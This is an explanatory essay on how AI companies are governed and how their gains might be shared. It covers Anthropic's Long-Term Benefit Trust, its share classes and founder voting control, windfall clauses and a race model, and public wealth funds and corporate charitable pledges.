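In 2023 Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which now elects a majority of the company's directors but has no financial stake in it. The profits stay with the investors. The OpenAI Foundation would be in roughly the same position if it sold its ordinary shares. Because the trustees don't profit from a launch, they have no financial reason to ignore the harm it might do to everyone else. Anthropic complicated the design in November 2026, when it sold shares to the public and gave its seven founders most of the votes that the trust does not hold.

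### A trust that holds votes and no money

A trust normally has beneficiaries, who can sue the trustees for running it badly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so it serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries. Its aim, which is also Anthropic's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the design as outside lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. The paper mentions no such right for the public, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit answers to two attorneys general.

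The trust has places for five trustees, none of whom may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board chose the original five after a year-long search, and Anthropic announced them in 2023. They included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Trustees now choose their successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

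Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health, has been a trustee from the start and chairs the trust. According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October 2026, when the trust already included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. One seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus the following month.

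The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove directors. At first it could elect only one director in five. Anthropic promised that this would grow to a majority within four years, and the trust reached that point in February 2026. Anthropic said it delayed the majority because it wanted time to correct an untested structure and because it thought a young company works best with few people involved in its decisions.

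Trustees do not run Anthropic or approve its models. The company expected them to leave ordinary business alone and concentrate on extreme events, for example by making sure its leaders had reason to test models for catastrophic risks even if a rival might launch first. They must also ensure that Anthropic balances its mission against stockholders' returns. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety, but the OpenAI Foundation, unlike Anthropic's trust, loses money when its company's share price falls.

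### Five classes of share

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each. The offering consisted of 980 million shares, worth $81.3bn, and all of them were Class A. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus, describes five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | General matters, one vote a share | Yes |
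| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | None |

Anthropic's Class N stock has no general vote, unlike OpenAI's Class N stock, whose holders appoint the directors. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), but neither can use its Class N shares to elect a director. If either sells those shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become Class A shares with voting rights.

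Other companies have given some owners more votes than their investment alone would give them. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also cites the New York Times as a precedent. A family trust elects most of the newspaper's board, and Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes. The special shares at both companies also entitle their owners to part of the profits, unlike Anthropic's Class T and Class F shares.

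### Counting the votes

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four choices needs an additional approval. If the founders or their allies on the board could withhold it, the trust and the founders would each fill three seats freely, and the last would go to someone both could accept. Anthropic's board would then look more like DeepMind's proposed 3-3-3 board than one with a secure majority for the trust.

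The founders vote through a company called Founder LLC, which owns the single Class F share. Each founder has one vote, and a majority normally decides, so any four of the seven can direct the share. Its voting weight adjusts to stay at 50.1% of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic issues, and the Class A shares carry the other 49.9%. The founders' candidate for one of the three seats would therefore win even if every Class A holder opposed them. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes Anthropic's warning that buyers cannot swing a vote "regardless of how they vote".

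The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 240 million for each founder after the offering, or 3.2% of the class and 1.6% of the general vote. Together, these shares add about 11 percentage points to the 50.1%, so the founders have roughly 61% of the general vote if they all agree.

If 240 million shares are 3.2% of Class A, the whole class has about 7.5 billion shares. The 980 million shares in the offering, for which buyers paid $81bn, are then 13% of the class and have about 6.5% of the general vote.

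Class A holders can settle a question only if the seven founders fail to reach a majority. This cannot happen when all seven vote yes or no, but if one abstained, the others could split 3–3. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the Class F share would then generally be voted in proportion to the Class A votes, provided that enough Class A holders took part. Even then, the founders' own shares would count for 22% of Class A.

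Investors accepted these terms, which gave them less power than earlier investors had. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for later investors to elect, but the founders' share now decides all three seats outside the trust's control. The stock still closed at $88.91 on its second day of trading. A fast-growing AI company can evidently raise a lot of money without giving investors control. Buyers might pay less if they had seen the trust's directors reject a profitable launch.

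The Class F share has no claim on profits, but the founders who vote it also hold Class A shares worth about $20bn each at $83 a share. A launch that raised the price by 1% would add $200m to each founder's wealth and nothing to a trustee's. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces but does not remove their personal gain. Anthropic's case for trusting them rests on their character and record. Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a filing covered by The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, and they did leave OpenAI together to start a company on their own terms.

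### Dismissing the chief executive

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Anthropic's customers and investors asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could see it happening.

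Israel's claim was well supported at the time, because the trust had elected only one of five directors. The directors it elected now hold a majority. The trust still cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but the board can.

If the trustees lost confidence in Amodei, their four directors could dismiss him by four votes to three, provided an ordinary majority is enough. If one of the four refused, the trust could replace that director and try again, though one seat requires additional approval. The founders could not remove the trust's directors through the general vote, because Class F carries no vote on those seats.

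The founders could still fight back by trying to take away the trust's powers, or by threatening to leave with much of the staff, as Altman's colleagues at OpenAI did. All seven have stayed at the company since 2021, and several run important parts of the research. Trustees who expected them to resign together would have to be very sure of their reasons before acting against them.

### Who can take away the trust's powers

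The trust's lawyers described three ways to change it under the 2023 rules. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. Until the trust gained its board majority, the trustees and the directors could also agree on one. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent, though the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic called this third route a failsafe, because it did not expect to get an experimental structure right the first time.

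In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, objected to the failsafe. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell how easily stockholders might abolish the trust or change its rules. He mainly objected that Anthropic took credit for the trust while keeping the relevant text secret, and he did not insist that the trustees have unlimited power. The share offering answered part of his complaint, since Anthropic had to file its charter and describe the rights of each share class.

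Legal scholars have defended the feature that worried Stein-Perlman. Fortune (2026) reported that Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's, and that the main difference is investors' ability to end the trust by a supermajority. They want to protect investors, whereas Stein-Perlman worried that investors would use this power just when the trustees were doing their job. Investors could use it against trustees who act bravely as well as those who act foolishly, and changing the size of the required supermajority would not prevent this.

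Reports before the offering put the required supermajority at 85%. That figure comes from the old charter, which Anthropic wrote before it issued the founders' share and created a voting class for employees. According to Libnanews, the final prospectus sets separate conditions for changing Class T, so the 85% threshold may no longer apply.

If an 85% rule still applied, the new share classes would change its effect. If the rule covered the general vote, outside investors could not reach 85% without the founders. The founders would start with 61% and need another 24 percentage points, or about three-fifths of the Class A votes held by others.

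The present route may be easier for them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the preliminary prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic has turned a protection for investors into one for insiders. The founders could use it if they persuaded their employees, but Amazon, Google and the public could not.

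There is a reasonable case for giving employees this role. They know the technology better than most investors do, and Class E shares carry no profits. OpenAI's staff in effect overruled its board in 2023 by threatening to leave, so Anthropic's arrangement gives a formal vote to people who would have power in a crisis anyway. Trustees can also make mistakes, and if they elected directors who cared only about sales, the founders and staff might defend the mission.

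But Anthropic's employees usually own Class A shares or options too. If the trust's directors held back a model and the share price fell, staff would lose money and might side with founders who promised to release it. The trust is therefore weakest when its directors are in dispute with a popular founder, which is also when an independent check would matter most.

### When the founders leave

Founder LLC's control becomes more concentrated as its members leave. A majority takes four founders when there are seven members, three when there are five and two when there are three. Two people could then direct 50.1% of the general vote, even if they had sold nearly all their own shares.

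Class F begins to expire only after there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. After another 450 days, Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. The whole process takes 540 days, or about a year and a half. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

Class A holders would then elect the three directors whom the founders now choose, and the trust would keep its four seats if Class T still existed. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also split into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace all the directors they elect at once. Companies once used staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, but many have abandoned them because they make directors less responsive to shareholders.

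Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone, but he sees it as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its membership supports that view, since Bernanke, Fontaine, Shah and Stubbs have distinguished careers in other fields and none is known mainly for technical work on AI safety, as Christiano was. They could elect directors who have that expertise or rely on advisers, though they would need to know which advisers to believe.

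Class T could also disappear or pass to someone who does not share the mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions, but they would no longer answer to the body that could dismiss them for neglecting those provisions, and shareholders might choose their successors.

### What the trustees can find out

Under their agreement with Anthropic, the trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company may refuse to protect customers' confidential information, or when the cost would be clearly unreasonable and far exceed the benefit. These exceptions are fairly narrow, and the more basic difficulty is that trustees cannot ask for a worrying test result if they do not know that anyone ran the test.

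The trustees' four directors can help them, because directors normally see more of a company's internal business than outsiders do. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But the directors and trustees get most of their information from staff who report to Amodei.

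The company also has some influence over who becomes a trustee. The 2023 rules required trustees to consult its directors and chief executive before appointing anyone, and the trustees must now notify the board's nominating and governance committee in advance. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board, which has made it easier for an executive to join the committee that is notified about future trustees. The committee can express a view on a candidate, but the notice requirement does not give it a veto.

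Trustees may also fail to use the powers they have. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman complained that the trust had not replaced Matheny or Christiano months after they left, and had not filled an empty board seat. He also worried that letting large stockholders enforce the trust might be a loophole. Enforcing a trust usually means asking a court to hold trustees to its terms, which is a weaker power than replacing them. This power may still tilt the trustees' incentives, since a rich investor can threaten to sue over excessive caution, while no member of the public appears able to sue over recklessness.

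### Suppliers without votes

Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought another $26bn of Anthropic's shares, all Class N, in a private sale alongside the public offering. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

These companies have influence through their contracts. Broadcom supplies computing equipment and offers Anthropic loans to help pay the rent on it. AMD agreed to buy up to $5bn of Anthropic stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and has paid half so far. Other terms cover when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner, who describes these arrangements, cautions that they do not show that any supplier has used its rights to pressure Anthropic.

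Anthropic's spending commitments may restrict its directors more than any threat from a supplier. It has committed roughly $900bn over many years, nearly all of it to computing and infrastructure, with $70.7bn due in the year after September 2026. If the board held back an important model for three months, Anthropic would still owe an average of $17.7bn over that time. It expected to keep about $117bn from the two share sales, so it could afford such a delay now. In later years it will have to pay mostly from revenue, which would make a long delay much harder to afford.

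Google's influence over DeepMind came partly from votes and partly from money. Class N shares carry no votes, but to limit the influence of money, Anthropic would also need several competing suppliers, large cash reserves or contracts that allow it to pause for safety without a penalty.

### Have the trustees changed a decision?

Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos, a powerful model that it first offered only to a limited group, is the most promising example. The trust advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, so its members may well have discussed the release. In an exchange that Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed the delay among the company's costly choices for safety. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were costly, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

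Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic delayed the model to its own disadvantage, but not that the trustees asked for the delay or that management would have acted differently without them. The founders had their own reasons to be careful, so it remains a plausible guess that the trust had influence. Minutes of a meeting, or a trustee's account of a disagreement that management lost, would be much stronger evidence.

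Another decision suggests the opposite. In February 2026, the same month the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. If the trustees objected, they did not prevent the change. They may have agreed with it, since a company that pauses alone can fall behind less careful rivals.

Oliver Hart, whose theory explains why control rights matter, signed a statement in November that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The statement came from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The signatories object to the abandoned promise and to Anthropic's use of AI to build better AI. These are criticisms of the company's conduct and do not show that the trust's design is at fault, but the trust was meant to reassure outsiders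 and has not reassured Hart.

### The same design inside a parent company

Google already holds non-voting shares in Anthropic, but it bought them as an outside investor and never had control to give up. To use the same design for DeepMind, Alphabet would have to exchange all its voting shares in DeepMind for non-voting ones and let a trust elect most of the directors.

Alphabet's shareholders would find this easier to accept than the global interest company, because Alphabet would keep its claim on DeepMind's profits. Its directors would still have to justify giving away control of a valuable business. They might do so if independence helped DeepMind keep researchers, but they could not take control back in a dispute.

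The trust would also have to keep its powers if Alphabet changed its mind. Under British law, a company normally needs the consent of a class of shareholders to alter that class's rights, so a trust with its own class of shares could refuse any change to them. Alphabet would also need to give up every other means of undoing the trust's powers, including amending the articles or moving DeepMind's staff and computers elsewhere in Google.

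Anthropic's original failsafe would not work as a safeguard here. When many investors own a company, requiring 85% of the votes to abolish a trust means they must first persuade one another. A parent that kept all the voting shares could abolish it alone and immediately. Alphabet would therefore have to give up its votes permanently, with no exception for emergencies, and rely on trustees it could not replace.

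## Sharing the gains without changing who is in charge

Benefit-sharing gives outsiders some of the cash-flow rights in a company while its existing owners keep the control rights. Alphabet, for example, could give away part of what DeepMind earns and keep every vote. Investors would earn less, but the money could support people who lose their jobs to AI or who never owned a share, so benefit-sharing mainly serves social justice. Because nobody new gains the power to stop a launch, it can affect existential risk only by weakening the incentive to rush.

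*Democratising AI* (2023), a paper on the different meanings of that phrase, gives several reasons for spreading the profits. They include reducing the harm from job losses and keeping countries that lag in AI from falling further behind. Another is that generative AI gets much of its value from training data that people produced over centuries. On that view, the public is owed the money, so it is odd for the companies to choose who gets it.

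### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extremely large. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for profits that a firm could not earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. The paper measures profit against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so that inflation and ordinary growth do not trigger the promise.

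Their example brackets work like an income tax. A company gives nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on the slice between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the slice between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. Suppose the world produces $100tn a year and one company makes a profit of $3tn:

| Slice of profit | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| First $100bn | 0% | Nothing |
| Next $900bn | 1% | $9bn |
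| Remaining $2tn | 20% | $400bn |
| Total: $3tn | 13.6% on average | $409bn |

The company always gains by earning more because it keeps at least half of every extra dollar. But under OpenAI's former cap, investors who had reached their limit would have gained nothing from further profit.

The lowest bracket starts at profits of 0.1% of world output, well below what most people would call a windfall. Saudi Aramco, the oil company, exceeded that in 2022, when it earned $161bn. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted small payments to begin early, to test the arrangement and show that signatories meant to keep their word.

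O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would receive the money. The people distributing it should be effective, accountable and legitimate in the public's eyes, but also acceptable to the developers. The money could pay for retraining, or for useful work that has no market, such as community service. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but a company can sign a clause without waiting for a political majority, and the money can cross borders more easily than tax revenue usually does.

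A company might sign because the promise costs little while a windfall remains unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5tn a year by 2060, when they expect world output to be $268tn. If it earned that much, it would owe $488bn a year. Discounting at about 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance of owing nothing, they put the present cost at $649m, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. In return, the company shows that it takes the public interest seriously. It may also face less pressure for drastic action against AI companies if people share in the gains.

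The low expected cost also helps make the promise lawful in the United States, where courts generally let directors give to charity if they can expect some benefit to the company. Courts judge such decisions by what the directors knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, shortly after investors valued the company at $100m. The options eventually earned him $5.3bn before tax, but that did not make the original grant excessive.

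This argument gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely. If the chance were 20%, the same promise would cost about $13bn, even if the date stayed at 2060. Directors of a listed AI company would find that much harder to justify to shareholders. DeepMind's founders faced a similar timing problem when they asked for independence.

### Would a windfall clause slow a race?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines whether a windfall clause would also make developers more careful. It uses Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's model of an AI race, in which each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company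 with nothing.

In the model, a company values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and seeing a rival win safely at 1 − *e*. The enmity *e* is 0 if losing is as good as winning and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by *Δ* in capability, and the leader chooses a safety level *s*, which is also the probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least *Δ* lower, which would give it about *s* − *Δ*, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* for staying behind. It therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no more than *Δ/e*, so the leader sets *s* to *Δ/e*, or chooses full safety if its lead is large enough. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time.

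Under a windfall clause the winner gives a fraction *τ* of the prize to good causes. If companies value each donated dollar at a fraction *v* of a dollar kept, the clause multiplies enmity by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τ* + *vτ*). The table continues the example with *v* at 0.75:

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Value to the leader | Value to the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
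| 13.6% | 55% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Half | 30% | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Two-thirds | 0% | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Both companies do better with a larger pledge, because the fall in risk is worth more to them than the money they give up. The clause works in this model because the losers also value the donations, so they have less reason to overtake. Reducing the winner's profit would not by itself change anyone's behaviour, as in the launch example at the start.

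Bova and colleagues find that companies become more willing to sign as the race gets more dangerous. In one typical case, two companies that do not yet know who will lead would both rather pledge the whole prize than have no clause, provided they value a donated dollar at 60 cents or more. Once companies learn who is ahead, they usually still prefer the clause to none, though the leader may want to renegotiate for a smaller pledge.

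The model assumes there is only one winner and nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster. It also assumes the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single company or state laboratory could block it by refusing. Companies must trust the winner to pay, but a winner with transformative AI might be powerful enough to defy a court. Investors also seem unlikely to value money given to strangers 75% as much as money they keep.

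Another difficulty is that the pledge is too small to remove the risk. The 13.6% in the table is what the $3tn company would give under O'Keefe's brackets, and it lowers the chance of disaster by only five percentage points. Removing the risk in this example would take a pledge about five times as large. The model therefore gives some support to a very generous clause, but much less to the modest one that companies would find easy to sign.

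### Public funds and AI dividends

In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman proposed giving every American adult a stake in the economy through an American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain size would pay an annual tax of 2.5% of their market value, in shares. Landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of private land, in cash. Altman estimated that within a decade the fund could pay each of 250 million adults about $13,500 a year.

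A company can pay a tax in shares even if it has no cash or profit. If it had a billion shares, it would issue 25 million new ones in the first year, slightly reducing each existing owner's stake. After ten years the public would have received about 22% of the company. Ordinary shares would also carry votes, so a government that wanted only to share the gains would need non-voting stock, like the Class N shares that Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic.

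In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a related idea, a Public Wealth Fund. The fund would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people, including those with no investments, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Altman has also discussed public equity in AI companies with lawmakers from both parties. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an American sovereign wealth fund on 1 June. When Anthropic announced a charitable fund that October, Elon Musk favoured the simpler method of "giving the shares directly to the public", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

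In 2024 Altman also suggested "universal basic compute", under which everyone would own a share of the computing capacity that runs a future AI model and could use, sell or donate it. This would give people access to the technology as well as money. But those with no use for their share would sell it, and their income would depend on the price of computing.

Payments from one company would be small even if it were highly profitable. Suppose the public owns 10% of a firm that earns $200bn and pays all of it to shareholders. The public would receive $20bn, or about $59 for each of 340 million Americans, which is roughly two hours' pay for a typical full-time worker. If the firm earned $3tn, each person would receive $882. Altman's $13,500 would require about $3.4tn a year, which is why he wanted to tax all large companies and private land.

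These figures are also optimistic, because fast-growing AI companies spend their money on computers and pay few or no dividends. OpenAI was still making a loss in late 2026. If the fund could sell a 10% stake in it at the November valuation of $1.25tn, each American would get a single payment of about $368, and the public would then have no claim on OpenAI's later profits.

### What the companies have promised and paid

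OpenAI and Anthropic have set aside far more money than they have given away. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its Foundation committed $25bn to curing diseases and protecting against AI's risks. Board chair Bret Taylor did not say how long that would take, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

The Foundation granted about $41m in 2025, roughly $1 for every $4,000 of its rights and shares in OpenAI, which were worth about $167bn (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). The comparison is a little harsh because the Foundation had received its new shares only two months before the end of the year. Still, the nonprofit had given just $7.6m in 2024, according to WTOP News.

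In March 2026 the Foundation pledged at least $1bn over the following year. At that rate it would need 25 years to spend the $25bn. American private foundations generally have to distribute 5% of their endowment each year. If that rule applied to the OpenAI Foundation, it would have to distribute more than $8bn a year. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026) reports that the Foundation had approved $1bn in grants within eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The article carries a notice that an AI system wrote it, so the figures need confirmation.

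Anthropic announced its fund a month before it sold shares to the public. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval. Its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. That baseline is the $83 offering price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. The first increase would become possible at about $124.50 a share.

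The fund's stake could depend heavily on how Anthropic counts the later steps. If the shares rose tenfold and each step were 50% of the original price, there would be 18 steps and the stake could reach 41%. If each step were instead a 50% rise from the last one, there would be five steps and the stake could reach 15%. Each increase is at the board's discretion, so the board could also add nothing.

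| Pledge | Size | Who chooses the causes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25bn, with no deadline | The Foundation |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, about $71bn at the offering price | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their equity, about $112bn at the offering price | The founders |
| Anthropic's employees | About $23bn, plus about $53bn in matching shares | The employees |

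The Straits Times reported that the founders made their pledge in the company's filing. Anthropic also adds up to three shares for each one its employees donate. TechCrunch estimated the amounts in the table. Anthropic says about 20% of its shares in total will serve public purposes. These gifts change who receives the money from the shares, but the founders keep their special voting share.

The Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic owns outright. An LLC can pay individuals directly, such as people who have lost their jobs, which a charity often cannot do. It also has no minimum annual payout and discloses less than a foundation. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political gifts and promised further details about the fund's governance. Anthropic's directors and managers will control the gifts unless those details give that control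 to someone else. The trust that elects four of the seven directors could influence the gifts only indirectly.

The public receives nothing until the fund sells its shares, gives them away or passes on dividends from them. Brian Mittendorf, the accounting professor, told the Associated Press that the announcement was more an intention to act in future "than an act now". Anthropic cannot claim a tax deduction until it transfers the shares to a public charity, so it has some reason to do so.

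### Donors choose the causes

Many of the people who choose the OpenAI Foundation's causes come from OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the work on AI resilience, which includes making models safer and preparing for biological threats. Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, leads the work with civil society, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). OpenAI appointed outside advisers in 2025, including the labour leader Dolores Huerta, who recommended extensive consultation with communities affected by AI, but their advice was not binding.

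This matters most where a cause conflicts with the company's business. Medical research is valuable and also makes OpenAI's technology look useful. A campaign for stricter limits on AI, or legal help for workers replaced by AI, might do as much good but would be awkward for the Foundation to fund. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's fund but warned against the "arrogance" of earlier technology donors who assumed that business success had taught them how to give.

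TechCrunch expects much of the money from Anthropic's employees to go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. That could pay for research that markets neglect. It could also make the people who assess Anthropic's safety financially dependent on its staff. Charities that keep donated Anthropic shares would lose money if a delayed launch lowered the share price.

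Paying everyone an equal dividend avoids this problem, since recipients can spend the money as they like. But an equal payment does little for those who lose the most. If one person in a hundred lost a job to AI, dividing the $20bn from the public stake among only those people would give each about $5,900 instead of $59. Someone would then have to decide whose job AI had taken, and a public body would have a better claim to do that than the company that sold the system.

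### Avoiding the trigger

A company that has signed a windfall clause can reduce what it owes by dividing its profits among several companies. If the company earning $3tn split into three that earned $1tn each, each would owe $9bn. The total would fall from $409bn to $27bn, even if the same shareholders owned all three. The company could also lower its reported profit by spending more on computers, or by buying chips at a high price from a supplier that had not signed and that its shareholders partly owned.

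O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that companies may use loopholes or accounting tricks, but think careful drafting and monitoring would solve part of the problem. For instance, a clause could count the profits of successor companies together. The split would hurt an equity fund less, because the fund would receive shares in all three companies. It could still lose out if managers moved valuable technology into a business where it held no shares.

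### People in other countries

A national fund gives a country's citizens a stake in AI but may leave everyone else with nothing. A call-centre worker in Manila could lose her job to an American system and receive no payment from an American fund. Under the windfall clause, the $3tn company's $409bn would come to about $50 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. If the money went only to Americans, each would receive about $1,200, so American voters might well prefer to keep it in the United States.

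O'Keefe and colleagues argue that one advantage of a private clause is that it can send money where it does the most good. Companies may still favour their home country, whose politicians can regulate them. In 2025, the OpenAI Foundation gave most of its grant money, $40.5m, to 208 American nonprofits, even though its mission is to benefit all of humanity.

### A public that profits from AI

People who receive an AI dividend may resist rules that would reduce it. In the launch example, owners gain $20bn from a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100tn of harm. A public fund with a 10% stake would receive $2bn, or about $6 for each American. If Americans suffered a quarter of the harm, their expected loss would be $25bn, or about $74 each. Well-informed voters would therefore oppose the launch. Others might not, because they would see the $6 in their bank accounts but would not see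 the risk unless the disaster happened.

Alaska offers some evidence of how strongly people defend such payments. The state has paid residents an annual dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80% of voters rejected a plan to use part of the fund's earnings for public services. This suggests that a government would struggle to reduce an AI dividend once people relied on it, even if safety required a long pause. A diversified fund would lessen this problem, because most of its income would come from outside AI. The Alaskan vote was about how to spend the money, so it does not show that residents would refuse to limit drilling.

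### Can a subsidiary promise its parent's money?

A subsidiary can promise its future profits, but its parent can largely decide whether there will be any. Suppose DeepMind had signed a deed promising future profits to an outside charity. English law enforces a promise made by deed even if the signer gets nothing in return. The charity could therefore have sued for money that fell due, and DeepMind would have had to pay it before distributing those profits to Alphabet. But DeepMind's directors had to run the company for Alphabet's benefit, so they would have needed Alphabet's support to sign, and Alphabet could have replaced them if they had tried to act alone.

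Alphabet could easily have made even a valid promise by DeepMind worthless, because DeepMind earned its income by billing other Alphabet companies while Google sold the products. If Gemini earned Google $500bn and Google paid DeepMind its running costs of $10bn a year plus 10%, DeepMind would report a profit of $1bn. It would owe nothing under O'Keefe's brackets, whereas Alphabet would owe at least $4bn on the whole group's profits. Tax rules require companies in a group to charge one another realistic prices, but experts can disagree widely about the price of technology that nobody else sells.

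A useful promise would therefore have to come from Alphabet, cover the whole group's profits and name a recipient that Alphabet did not control. DeepMind's founders could have asked for one when they sold the company to Google in 2014. A windfall from AI seemed remote then, so Google might have thought the promise would cost it little. The recipient could have enforced it without DeepMind's help. By the time the founders were negotiating for independence, Alphabet already owned DeepMind, and they would have had to ask for the promise as a favour.

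## Public and cooperative ownership

An AI dividend gives people money but leaves the company's owners in charge. Public and cooperative ownership would give votes to people who now have none. A government could own an AI laboratory on its citizens' behalf, or several governments could run one together. A public body could also build its own model without taking over private firms. In a cooperative, workers, users or the people who supplied the training data could own the company as members.

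### Whom can the public vote out?

Many people on the left would deny that a company run by a well-meaning board is post-capitalist. Its directors may turn down profits and care about humanity, but the people affected by their decisions cannot dismiss them. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and the directors of DeepMind's planned company might have been its only members. Senator Bernie Sanders argued for democratic control in a June 2026 statement from his office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, saying that billionaires should not decide the future of a technology built on everyone's knowledge "behind closed doors in Silicon Valley". He wants the public to be able to slow AI down as well as profit from it.

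The usual objection to public ownership is that governments are slow, open to lobbying and inclined to seek weapons. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares fast AI development to a military campaign, which needs commanders who can use their judgement and would fail if regulators ran it by issuing codes.

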